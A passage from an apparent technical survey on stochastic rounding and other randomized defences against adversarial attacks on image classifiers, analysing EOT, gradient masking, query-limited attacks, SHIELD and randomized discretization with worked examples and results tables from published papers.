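| 0.45 → 0.481 | 1 → 1 | 0.90 → 0.96 |

Stochastic rounding doesn't reduce the total damage. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the attack flips 6.3% of them with certainty under nearest rounding, while under stochastic rounding it adds 6.3 percentage points to every pixel's chance of rounding up. The pixel at 0.24 benefits, but the one at 0.10, which was safe under nearest rounding, now rounds the wrong way in 20% of draws even without an attack.

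Blurring the boundary doesn't move it if the defender takes a majority vote across random draws. For a single pixel, the vote still changes at 0.25, as it does with nearest rounding. The pixel at 0.24 rounds up in 48% of draws before the attack and 54% after it, so the majority changes from rounding down to rounding up. Blurring can help only if the network combines many pixels.

### From one pixel to a whole image

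Let f be the network's output for a rounded image, and F the expected classifier, its average over all possible roundings. If every pixel rounds independently, then

F(x) = Σ f(c) · w₁(c) · w₂(c) · … · wₙ(c)

The sum runs over the corners c of the grid cell around the image, meaning every combination of upper and lower levels. The weight wᵢ(c) is pᵢ, the chance that pixel i rounds up, if the corner uses the upper level for that pixel, and 1 − pᵢ if it uses the lower one. For the two-pixel network,

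F = 0.24 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.3 + 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.588

So the expected classifier interpolates between the network's outputs at the corners. It has no jumps, even where an image crosses from one cell to the next, because a pixel exactly on a level always rounds to that level. The cell containing a small colour image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, so the attacker and the defender both have to estimate F from random draws.

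Within a cell, the slope of F in pixel i is

(average of f when pixel i rounds up − average of f when it rounds down) / Δ

In the example, the average estimate for cat is 0.54 when A rounds up and 0.66 when it rounds down, so the slope is −0.12/0.5 = −0.24. This matches the attacker's averaged gradient. Raising both pixels by 8/255 lowers F from 0.588 to 0.572.

In the formula, A's slope is small because A's effect depends on how B rounds, and is −0.8 in some draws and +0.6 in others. If a pixel had the same effect however the others rounded, averaging wouldn't reduce its slope. Averaging therefore makes a network less sensitive only if the network is nonlinear over distances of about one quantization step.

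This benefit can remain even when an attacker knows the average behaviour, because it is a property of F itself. Blurred gradients don't protect against such an attacker, who can use the gradient of F instead. But F may still have adversarial examples, and its smoothness sets only a loose limit on them. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, explain this limit using a closely related method, which compares each pixel with a randomly placed threshold. The original and attacked pixels give different results only if the threshold falls between them. For stochastic rounding with Δ = 0.5 and a budget of 8/255, this has a 6.3% chance of happening at each pixel. In an image with 3,072 values, about 193 would change on average, so a useful guarantee needs a much smaller total perturbation.

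### The unbiasedness objection

Stochastic rounding preserves the average value of every pixel, including the ones an attacker has changed. In *RSC-SNN*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show how this affects a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. They study Poisson coding, which turns each pixel into a 1 with probability equal to its value and into a 0 otherwise. This is stochastic rounding with Δ = 1. The layer's average output is Wx for a clean image x and W(x + δ) for an image with an adversarial perturbation δ, the same as without rounding.

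The noise from rounding is also too small to hide the attack's effect. In the earlier example of a model with 3,072 inputs and weights averaging 0.1 in size, an attack of 0.031 per pixel shifted the output by about 9.5. Suppose every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. With Δ = 0.5 and evenly spread pixel values, rounding adds an average variance of Δ²/6, or about 0.042, to each pixel. The variance of the output is then 3,072 × 0.1² × 0.042, or about 1.3, so the typical noise is about 1.1. The attack's effect is over eight times larger because it grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

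Liu and colleagues observe that with coarser rounding, the clean and attacked images differ in fewer places, and they take this as a sign that rounding weakens the attack. But the remaining differences are larger, so the average change stays the same, as it does with nearest rounding.

Any lasting protection must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of the network. A larger step smooths these over a wider range, but it also adds more noise, since doubling Δ quadruples the maximum variance. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, increasing the step from 1/8 to 1/2 raised robust accuracy from almost zero but lowered clean accuracy by about five points.

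The same trade-off appears when a network rounds its activations. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks*, analysed very wide networks with random weights and activations of −1 or 1. They calculated how similar two inputs remain after each layer, where a correlation of 1 means that they are identical. In the simplest case, deterministic rounding turns a correlation C into

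(2/π) · arcsin(C)

This curve is infinitely steep at C = 1, so the correlation between nearly identical inputs falls quickly. A correlation of 0.99, for example, falls to 0.91 in one layer. With stochastic rounding, the formula becomes (2/π) · arcsin(C/B), where B is greater than 1 and increases with the noise. If the values before rounding have a variance of 1, B is about 4/3, and a correlation of 0.99 falls to 0.533.

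But the correlation between two copies of the same input, each with its own random draws, falls to 0.540. The small difference between the inputs now lowers the correlation by only 0.007 instead of 0.09, but the noise has already removed almost half of it. Blumenfeld and colleagues conclude that stochastic rounding can only reduce the number of layers a network can carry information about its input through.

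### Gaussian noise, with and without rounding

Adding Gaussian noise to each pixel also preserves the average and blurs the boundary, so the unbiasedness objection applies to it too. The main difference is that Gaussian noise has the same variance, σ², at every pixel, while the variance of rounding noise depends on the pixel's value, so an attacker can change it. With Poisson coding, for instance, raising a pixel from 0.10 to 0.13 increases its variance from 0.09 to 0.113. Wu and colleagues expect the constant noise to be more stable for this reason. They also call the two methods equivalent in theory, which is hard to reconcile with the difference in variance.

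*Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks* (Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind, 2023) also compares random rounding of the input to randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. The paper's quantizer can move a pixel beyond the two nearest levels, so it can add more noise without a coarser grid. With 16 levels and a wide spread, this also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 86.7%, from 91.7% for the original network.

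*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) adds Gaussian noise to each pixel and then rounds it to the nearest level. If the noise is narrow, this moves pixels towards the nearer level on average, unlike the uniform noise that produces stochastic rounding. This bias can remove part of the attack.

Suppose the levels are 0 and 1 and σ is 0.15, the noise that Zhang and Liang used on handwritten digits. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.10 to 0.20, its chance of rounding to 1 goes from 0.4% to 2.3%. The average rounded value rises by only 0.019, about a fifth of the attacker's change, whereas stochastic rounding would pass on the full 0.1. But raising a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55, across the midpoint between the levels, increases its average rounded value by 0.26, more than twice the attacker's change.

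Even there, rounding after adding noise can't make the clean and attacked images easier to tell apart. Zhang and Liang show this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how distinguishable two probability distributions are. With Gaussian noise alone, a change of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.22 at any pixel value. Rounding afterwards reduces it to 0.14 for the pixel at 0.45 and to 0.012 for the one at 0.10.

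The method therefore works best when most pixels start close to a level, so Zhang and Liang choose the levels from each image's own colours. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against an attack with a budget of 4/255 that averaged 100 gradients at every step. Gaussian noise alone gave 11.4% accuracy, and adding a smooth version of the rounding, which the attack could differentiate directly, raised this to 28.3%. In a further test, replacing the image's own colours with eight fixed ones cut accuracy from 30.5% to 15.9%.

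## Does averaging over the randomness undo the defence?

Zhang and Liang's 100-gradient attack was an example of expectation over transformation (EOT), the standard attack on random defences. An ordinary PGD step uses the gradient from a single random draw of the network. An EOT step runs the same image through the network m times, with fresh random draws each time, and follows the average:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign((g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)/m))

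Here gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on the jth draw. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so with enough draws the attacker's average approaches the gradient of the average loss, which is a fixed function of the image. If the network rounds, the attacker also needs BPDA to obtain each gⱼ. Averaging removes the noise in these estimates but not their bias, so in the earlier one-pixel example the average converges to −1.4 instead of the true slope of −1.5.

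The attacker can average the gradients over a random sample of roundings instead of working through all of them. A small colour image can have 2³⁰⁷² possible roundings, but the error of the average depends only on how much the gradients vary and how many roundings the attacker samples. In the same way, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

### How many draws an attacker needs

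Suppose that one pixel's gradient has mean μ and standard deviation s across random draws. The average of m draws has the same mean but a standard deviation of only s/√m. If the gradients are roughly normally distributed, the average has the right sign with probability

Φ(√m · |μ|/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table takes a noisy case, where the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation. The last column returns to the model with 3,072 inputs, in which a perfect one-step attack shifted the output by about 9.5, and supposes that every pixel's gradient is this noisy.

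| Draws averaged | Chance of the right sign | Average shift in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 62% | 2.4 |
| 25 | 69% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 84% | 6.5 |
| 400 | 98% | 9.1 |

Averaging over 400 draws restores the attack to almost its full strength. With only one draw, 46% of the pixels move the wrong way and cancel most of the effect of the 54% that move the right way.

The number of draws needed grows with the square of s/μ, so if the mean is a hundredth of the standard deviation, reaching the same 98% takes 40,000 draws. A defender can lower the ratio of mean to noise by adding noise, which reduces accuracy on clean inputs, or by making the average classifier less sensitive to small input changes, which is real robustness.

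The two-pixel network from the previous section needs far fewer draws. For pixel B, the average of ten draws has the right sign 95% of the time, compared with 40% for a single draw.

### The random defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on unhelpful gradients. They broke six of those seven completely, including three that used randomness, and broke the other partly.

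Stochastic activation pruning sets some activations in each layer to zero at random, with odds that depend on their size, and scales up the others to compensate. It closely resembles stochastic rounding, which also picks between two values at random while preserving the average. The original tests used only attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues ran an iterative attack that averaged over 10 random draws at each step. They also had to fix the backward pass, which divided by numbers close to zero and made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of about 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

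Athalye and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, where an attack succeeds only if the network is wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.031 was still below 10%.

Another defence resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which gives 12,528 combinations. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of these and measured 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack on a larger set computationally impossible. But EOT can draw new combinations at every step instead of covering them all. It reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, even by the ten-out-of-ten standard.

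The remaining random defence rebuilt each image, either from a random selection of its pixels or from patches of clean images. Its designers reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest versions and thought it crucial that attackers couldn't know the random draws. Athalye and colleagues used EOT and BPDA to reduce the accuracy to 0%, knowing only the distribution of the draws.

### Attacks that average over their own steps

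Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether published EOT attacks on five defences had needed EOT. They reran the attacks with one draw per step, which turns EOT off, and retuned the number and size of the steps. The original attacks had all succeeded 100% of the time.

| Defence | Original attack, steps × draws | Steps without EOT | Success without EOT |
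|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 1,000 × 30 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical test for adversarial examples | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that ordinary attacks suffice if they take more and smaller steps, but only the last two of the five defences needed more steps, and three needed smaller ones. One of the five also isn't clearly random, since the supplement to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* describes it as a discontinuous activation function.

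Small steps help the attacker because the errors cancel over the course of the attack. Suppose a pixel's gradient has the right sign 54% of the time and the budget is 8/255. With steps of 2/255, the pixel wanders across its permitted range and ends up, on average, only about 2/255 in the right direction. With steps of 0.1/255, it drifts the right way and settles at around 7.4/255 after roughly a thousand steps.

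But this averages the signs of the gradients, whereas EOT averages the gradients themselves. Most single draws give pixel B's gradient the wrong sign, so an attack without EOT pushes the pixel the wrong way however small the steps are. Random rounding can produce skewed gradients like these, which is a reason to keep EOT when testing the defence.

EOT also helps when there is a lot of noise. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers that add Gaussian noise to every pixel, trying to force a particular wrong answer. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an attack that took 100 steps and averaged 10 draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. With a standard deviation of 0.25, PGD did well without EOT if it ran for longer.

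Stochastic rounding of pixels usually adds noise near the low end of this range. If pixel values are evenly spread, rounding to levels at 0, 0.5 and 1 gives a standard deviation of about 0.20, and rounding every pixel to pure black or white gives about 0.41. The comparison is rough because rounding noise isn't Gaussian, but it suggests that only very coarse rounding would seriously slow an attacker who averages over many samples.

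### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues also argue that training a network to cope with a random defence weakens the defence. Noise lowers accuracy on clean images, so the defender trains the network on noisy images to recover it. As the network learns to give the same answer whatever the random draw, a property they call invariance, the noise also stops disrupting attacks.

They prove this for a simple model. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +1 for one class or −1 for the other. The undefended classifier checks whether x is positive. The attacker can move x by up to ε. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack, which for this classifier is

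Φ(1 − ε)/Φ(1)

The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and variance σ². At first this makes the classifier lopsided, because the noise shifts every input upwards. Retraining moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to correct for the shift, and the robustness becomes

Φ((1 − ε)/√(1 + σ²)) / Φ(1/√(1 + σ²))

Finally, the defender takes a majority vote over many draws. The noise is symmetric around its mean, so the vote depends only on whether x is positive, which is the undefended classifier again. The theorem states that in this setting, robustness strictly falls as invariance rises. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formulas give these percentages:

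| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

The last column shows the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe. The middle column shows that, by the usual definition of robust accuracy, the undefended classifier in this example is at least as good as every defended one. Noise makes the classifier wrong about many borderline inputs before any attack, so the attacker has fewer correct answers to overturn.

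Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with real networks. They tested BaRT, a defence that chains together random image transformations from a set of 25, using up to six at a time on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but the success rate of attacks also rose, to nearly 100%. The full version of BaRT took three years to break, and *DRIFT* (2025) reports that attacks combining BPDA and EOT reduced its accuracy to below 10% on two networks.

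Only part of this argument carries over to stochastic rounding. Retraining on rounded images teaches a network to cope with rounding noise, and averaging over draws produces a fixed classifier that an attacker can target. But stochastic rounding is unbiased, so retraining has no shift to correct. Its noise also varies with the pixel's value, while the noise in the theorem is the same everywhere.

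A majority vote doesn't necessarily restore the undefended classifier either. Suppose a classifier checks whether a pixel is above 0.2, and the defender rounds the pixel at random to 0 or 0.5. The majority vote then changes at 0.25 instead of 0.2. In a network that takes many pixels as input, averaging can also smooth the output, an effect the one-dimensional model leaves out.

Complete invariance to rounding would make a network safer. A network that gave the right answer at every corner of an image's grid cell would resist every attack within that cell, because the attacked image could only round to the same corners as the original, with different odds. But training can't come close to covering all 2³⁰⁷² corners, and a network that handles typical roundings may still fail on unusual ones, as Goodfellow and colleagues' noise-trained network did on adversarial examples.

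### The defender's draws

If the defender's leftover randomness protects a network, averaging it away should make attacks more successful. Däubener and Fischer tested this on six random networks, including ones with random weights, noisy inputs or dropout, which switches off units at random. The attacker always averaged 100 draws for a single gradient step, and the defender averaged between 1 and 100 draws for each prediction.

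For five of the six networks, going from 1 to 100 defender draws changed accuracy under attack by less than a point. One CIFAR-10 network, for example, went from 42.6% to 42.8%. The sixth gained 3.3 points under attack and 6.6 points on clean images. A defender therefore has little reason to rely on a single draw, since averaging improves clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. The results also suggest that any robustness these networks have comes from their average behaviour rather than the randomness of the final draw.

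The attacker's draws matter much more. Accuracy under attack fell for every network as the attacker averaged more of them.

The attacker should match the defender's rule for combining draws as well. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one draw and 0.1 on another, and the defender averages these probabilities. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, and its gradient is inversely proportional to that probability. An attacker who averages the gradients of the two losses therefore gives the 0.1 draw nine times as much weight, although the network is already wrong there. Computing the loss from the averaged probabilities avoids this imbalance.

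### Five signs of gradient masking, and a defence that shows none

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is relying on misleading gradients:

1. One-step attacks work better than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack gets stuck.
2. Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows more.
3. An attack with no limit on its budget succeeds less than 100% of the time, although it could replace the image entirely.
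4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but later papers often treated it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations on every forward pass, with the amount of noise learned during adversarial training. Its designers had reported none of the five signs.

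Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them with ten-step PGD. These are the accuracies (%) for noise in the weights, with one learned noise level per layer:

| Budget | Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with 25-draw EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Without noise | 82.9 | 65.4 | – |
| 2/255 | With noise | 83.2 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| 4/255 | Without noise | 78.1 | 50.9 | – |
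| 4/255 | With noise | 82.0 | 60.6 | 44.5 |

At 4/255, the noise seemed to add almost 10 points of robust accuracy, but under EOT the network did 6 points worse than one without noise. The other four versions also did worse than the network without noise at both budgets. So did three versions for a vision transformer, a different type of network, although the attack there averaged over only five draws.

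The signs probably didn't reveal this because noise slows an attack without stopping it. More steps and larger budgets still help, so the attack appears to work properly even though it uses its budget inefficiently. The noise may also have weakened adversarial training, which uses the same kind of attack to produce its examples. This would be the same problem that thermometer encoding had, and it would explain why the noisy network had higher clean accuracy but less real robustness.

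Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the list but caution that even this may miss some cases. The number of draws matters too. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.1% accuracy for a random CIFAR-10 defence under 100-step PGD with five draws per step. It cites a black-box attack's doing worse than the white-box ones as evidence against masking. If the gradients were as noisy as in the table of draws above, five draws would give the right sign only 59% of the time, so a run with many more draws would be a useful check.

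### Attackers with a limited number of queries

EOT takes m times as much computation as an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The argument is weaker when the attacker can only query someone else's model, since the owner may charge for queries, limit them or notice thousands of near-identical images.

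Noise also does more harm to these attackers because, without access to gradients, they have to estimate slopes by comparing outputs. Suppose that changing an image slightly lowers the true class's score by 0.001, and that random rounding makes each score vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.07, about 70 times the change the attacker wants to measure. The attacker would have to average about 5,000 repeats of each query to reduce the noise to the size of that change.

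Larger changes are easier to detect, and Square Attack uses them. It alters random squares of the image and keeps any alteration that reduces the true class's lead over its closest rival. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran Square Attack against several random defences for a CIFAR-10 network, averaging repeated queries to cancel the noise. Their own defence multiplies all the logits by one random number, drawn anew for each query. The other two columns show a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the input pixels. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, about what stochastic rounding would produce with 20 steps between black and white. The figures are attack success rates (%) at a budget of 0.05.

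| Queries averaged | Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Input noise, 0.01 | Input noise, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 | 56.8 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 77.4 | 67.2 |
| 10 | 55.5 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| 25 | 62.5 | 97.0 | 94.9 |
| 50 | 72.2 | 92.8 | 91.4 |
| 100 | 74.1 | 83.7 | 84.9 |

Averaging 25 queries was enough to defeat input noise almost completely. The attack succeeded less often when it averaged more than 25, probably because repeating each query so many times left the attacker with too few steps. Dashtbani and colleagues used a different set of test images for 25 or more queries, which may explain part of the jump in success from 10 to 25.

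Random scaling held up better. It never changes the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect accuracy, but it makes the scores very unreliable. If the two leading classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, multiplying the logits by 0.5 reduces the reported lead from 0.2 to 0.1, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 0.97. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could remove the randomness with enough repeated queries, and that the method has little effect on attackers who use only the predicted label.

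An attacker may also be able to get round the defence without averaging. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three largest logits, in descending order, the ratio (z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃) stays the same when all three are multiplied by the same number, and it falls to zero as the top two become equal. An attacker who sees the scaled logits, as Dashtbani and colleagues assume, could minimize this ratio instead of the lead. Their adaptive attack averages scores and doesn't use this ratio, so 74% may underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

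Random rounding of the input lacks this weakness because it doesn't scale every logit by the same factor. It can also change the predicted label of an image near a decision boundary, which hinders attackers who see only labels. But it lowers clean accuracy, as input noise does. Noise of 0.02 lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in these tests.

Researchers disagree about whether randomness is an advantage against query attacks. An earlier deterministic defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, distorts the scores so that the true class's lead sometimes appears to grow when it is shrinking. Dashtbani and colleagues beat it by reversing the search whenever progress stalled, which raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. They take this as an argument for randomness, because an attacker can learn to exploit a fixed distortion.

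Fu, Guo and Luo (*Dashed Line Defense*, 2026) broke the same defence with a similar trick but proposed a deterministic defence to replace it. Their method reports the lead on one of two scales. On the higher scale, the reported lead shrinks as the true lead shrinks, and on the lower one it grows. The scale keeps switching as the true lead changes, so the attacker can't tell from the reported lead whether a change to the input has reduced the true lead.

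Fu and colleagues considered choosing the scale at random but rejected this as the default. An attacker could submit the same image until both scores had appeared, then follow the larger one, which always moves with the true lead. They estimate that this takes five queries on average if the scales are equally likely. It actually takes three, the average number of coin tosses needed to see both heads and tails, so the random version is even weaker than they thought.

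The paper's tests don't reveal this weakness, because none of the attacks averaged over repeated queries. On one ImageNet network, the lowest accuracy under any of four versions of Square Attack was 61.3% for the random defence and 60.9% for the deterministic one. Even the 60.9% is weak evidence of robustness, because it comes from a version that sometimes accepts changes that weaken the attack. That version left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% under the standard version.

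In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) also reject randomness, arguing that attackers can average it out. Their defence changes the reported probabilities deterministically so that the gradient an attacker infers points away from the true one. Sadeghzadeh, one of its designers, also worked on random scaling.

Query limits protect a model only while the attacker has to query it at every step. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to work out how a remote model transforms its inputs and then average over the randomness on a local copy, unless the defender keeps changing the range of possible transformations.

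## What happens when input pixels are randomly rounded?

Rounding the input is the easiest kind of stochastic quantization to add to an existing network, because it only requires processing each image before the network classifies it. SHIELD compresses each block of an image by a random amount. Randomized discretization, from Zhang and Liang, adds noise to an image and then reduces it to a few colours. Stochastic quantization encoding, from Liu and colleagues, applies plain stochastic rounding at every time step of a spiking network. All three defences raised accuracy under attack in their designers' own tests, but how much the attackers knew about the defence varied widely between those tests.

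### Random compression of image blocks

*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) bases its defence on JPEG compression. JPEG divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each as a sum of patterns, from smooth shading to fine detail. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for fine detail because people notice it less. Adversarial perturbations tend to contain a lot of fine detail, so this rounding can remove much of them. A quality setting from 1 to 100 controls the step sizes, and lower settings round more coarsely.

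SHIELD compresses each block at a JPEG quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. In the standard JPEG tables, a pattern whose step is 16 at quality 50 has steps of 40, 20, 13 and 6 at these four settings, so a strength of 14 is rounded to 0, 20, 13 or 12. Only the choice of step is random, and the result is biased, averaging 11.25 here instead of 14. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 1,400 blocks, which gives 4¹⁴⁰⁰ possible versions. Four networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of the four qualities, then vote on the answer.

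Das and colleagues tested SHIELD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They computed the attacks on the original network without compression, so the attacker was unaware of the defence. The table gives accuracy (%), and the last two attacks had a budget of 4/255.

| Defence | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | Iterative FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG at quality 90 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
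| JPEG at quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

Ordinary JPEG compression accounts for most of the improvement. A vote among eight retrained networks, each using one fixed JPEG quality, did slightly better than SHIELD both without an attack (73.5%) and under FGSM (59.9%), so the rest of the improvement didn't come from randomness. Das and colleagues added the randomness to make the compression harder for an attacker to estimate, but none of these attackers tried to do so.

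Some of SHIELD's designers later helped test it against attackers who knew how it worked. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation so that gradients could pass through it. They compressed the whole image at each of the four qualities instead of sampling random mixtures of blocks, ran each version through all four networks, and averaged the 16 sets of logits. They then ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, targeting the class to which the networks gave the lowest probability.

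| What the attacker has | SHIELD's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3 |
| The type of network only | 38.1 |
| The compression method too, but must train substitute networks | 21.4 |
| The compression method and one of the four networks | 20.3 |
| Everything | 1.7 |

The attacker's budget is four times the one in the first table, which explains part of the drop. But every attacker in the second table had the same budget, so the fall from 38.1% to 1.7% is due to differences in what the attackers knew. Sixteen fixed combinations were enough to defeat a defence with 4¹⁴⁰⁰ possible outputs, presumably because the network responds to a patchwork of the four qualities much as it does to any one of them.

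Cornelius and colleagues also trained the four networks from scratch to make them less alike. The attacker could then push 48.9% of images into the chosen class, down from 64.3%. Accuracy was still just 2.2%, so this helps only against an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer.

They also found a mistake in the original tests. SHIELD's code cropped each image to its centre before classifying it, but the attacks had left out this step. Further experiments showed that the cropping had contributed significantly to the reported robustness.

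### Rounding to an image's own colours

Zhang and Liang designed randomized discretization for attackers who know the whole defence. It needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. Pick 100 pixels at random from the image and add Gaussian noise to their colours.
2. Choose a few of these noisy colours as centres, one at a time, favouring colours far from those already chosen.
3. Add fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel in the image.
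4. Replace each noisy pixel with the nearest centre, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

Suppose a greyscale image has values from 0 to 255, the centres are 40, 120 and 200, and the noise has a standard deviation of 32. A pixel of 75 becomes 40 in 56% of draws and 120 in nearly all the others. If an attacker raises the pixel to 79, it becomes 40 in 51% of draws. A pixel that starts at 40 stays there in 89% of draws, and raising it by the same 4 levels lowers this only to 87%.

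To get usable gradients, Zhang and Liang attack a smooth version of the defence. Like Chen and colleagues' attack on deterministic rounding, this version replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the centres. A centre at distance d from the pixel has a weight proportional to exp(−αd²). With Zhang and Liang's α of 40/255², a noisy pixel of 70 in the example becomes about 62, whereas the real defence would make it 40.

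The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs from a 2017 competition, which an undefended network classified with 99.3% accuracy. The defence used five centres and noise of 32/255. The attack took ten PGD steps. Against the random defences, it averaged 100 gradients at each step, well above the 10 to 30 that *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives as typical. The table gives accuracy (%) at three budgets.

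| Defence | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Four fixed levels per colour channel | 20.4 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| JPEG | 22.4 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 30.7 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gaussian noise only | 57.3 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Randomized discretization | 56.0 | 46.0 | 29.4 |
| Smooth version | 60.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |

At the smallest perturbation budget, noise alone did as well as noise followed by rounding, but at 4/255, rounding added 18 points. Rounding without noise helped very little, even when pixels were rounded to colours taken from the image itself, so the defence needs both.

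More noise or fewer centres improved robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images. Zhang and Liang report that a milder version, with half the noise and ten centres, had a clean accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 97.1% for the same network without the defence. The version in the table uses more noise and fewer centres, so it probably loses more accuracy.

The smooth version of the defence also raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 5.8% to 39.5% at 4/255. That network had been trained only against one-step attacks and had little resistance to PGD.

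On handwritten digits, the result depended on the network. Rounding raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 12.0% to 94.4% at a budget of 0.1. But it made Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had 92.7% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, slightly less robust. Zhang and Liang suggest that this network was already robust and adapted to unrounded digits, so changing its input did more harm than good.

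### Are ten attack steps enough?

The 29.4% figure comes from a far better test than SHIELD's original one. The attack also worked well against at least one other random defence, since random resizing did no better than no defence at 4/255. Zhang and Liang also checked two of their choices in designing the attack. Averaging more gradients made it much stronger at first, but further averaging helped less. Replacing the usual loss with one based on logits lowered the smooth version's accuracy at 4/255 only slightly, from 28.3% to 26.4%.

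Ten steps is still a short attack. The undefended network kept 16.0% accuracy at 1/255 and 2.3% at 4/255, so the attack may have missed some adversarial examples even without a defence. Gao and colleagues found that running PGD for longer worked well, even without averaging, at the lower noise level they tested, which is about twice the level here. An obvious comparison would be 100 steps with ten draws each, which would use the same 1,000 gradients per image as this attack.

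The comparison with Gaussian noise may also favour rounding. Rounding to a few colours makes the output change quickly near the boundaries between colours and slowly elsewhere, even in the smooth version. Ten steps may therefore be enough to attack an image with added noise but too few to find the best attack on a rounded one. Some of the 18-point gain could disappear in a longer attack.

The attack on the true defence has another weakness. Zhang and Liang made the adversarial examples on the smooth version and then transferred them, while Athalye and colleagues found it important to keep the real rounding in the forward pass. This probably matters less here, because the smooth version had almost the same accuracy. But an ordinary gradient through either version ignores how changing the image also changes which colours the defence is likely to choose as centres.

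Accuracy is much higher against attacks that ignore the defence. Zhang and Liang ran the competition's three winning attacks, at a budget of 8/255, against an adversarially trained network with the milder version of their defence. Average accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 55.1% for the best of the three winning defences. But rounding to four fixed levels, which had almost no effect in the white-box test, gave 64.0% accuracy.

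There seems to be no published attack built specifically for randomized discretization since then. Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, did retest it as a baseline for their own defences, which round patches of pixels together. They used CIFAR-10, 20 steps of PGD and noise of only 4/255, an eighth of the amount in the ImageNet test. These are the accuracies (%):

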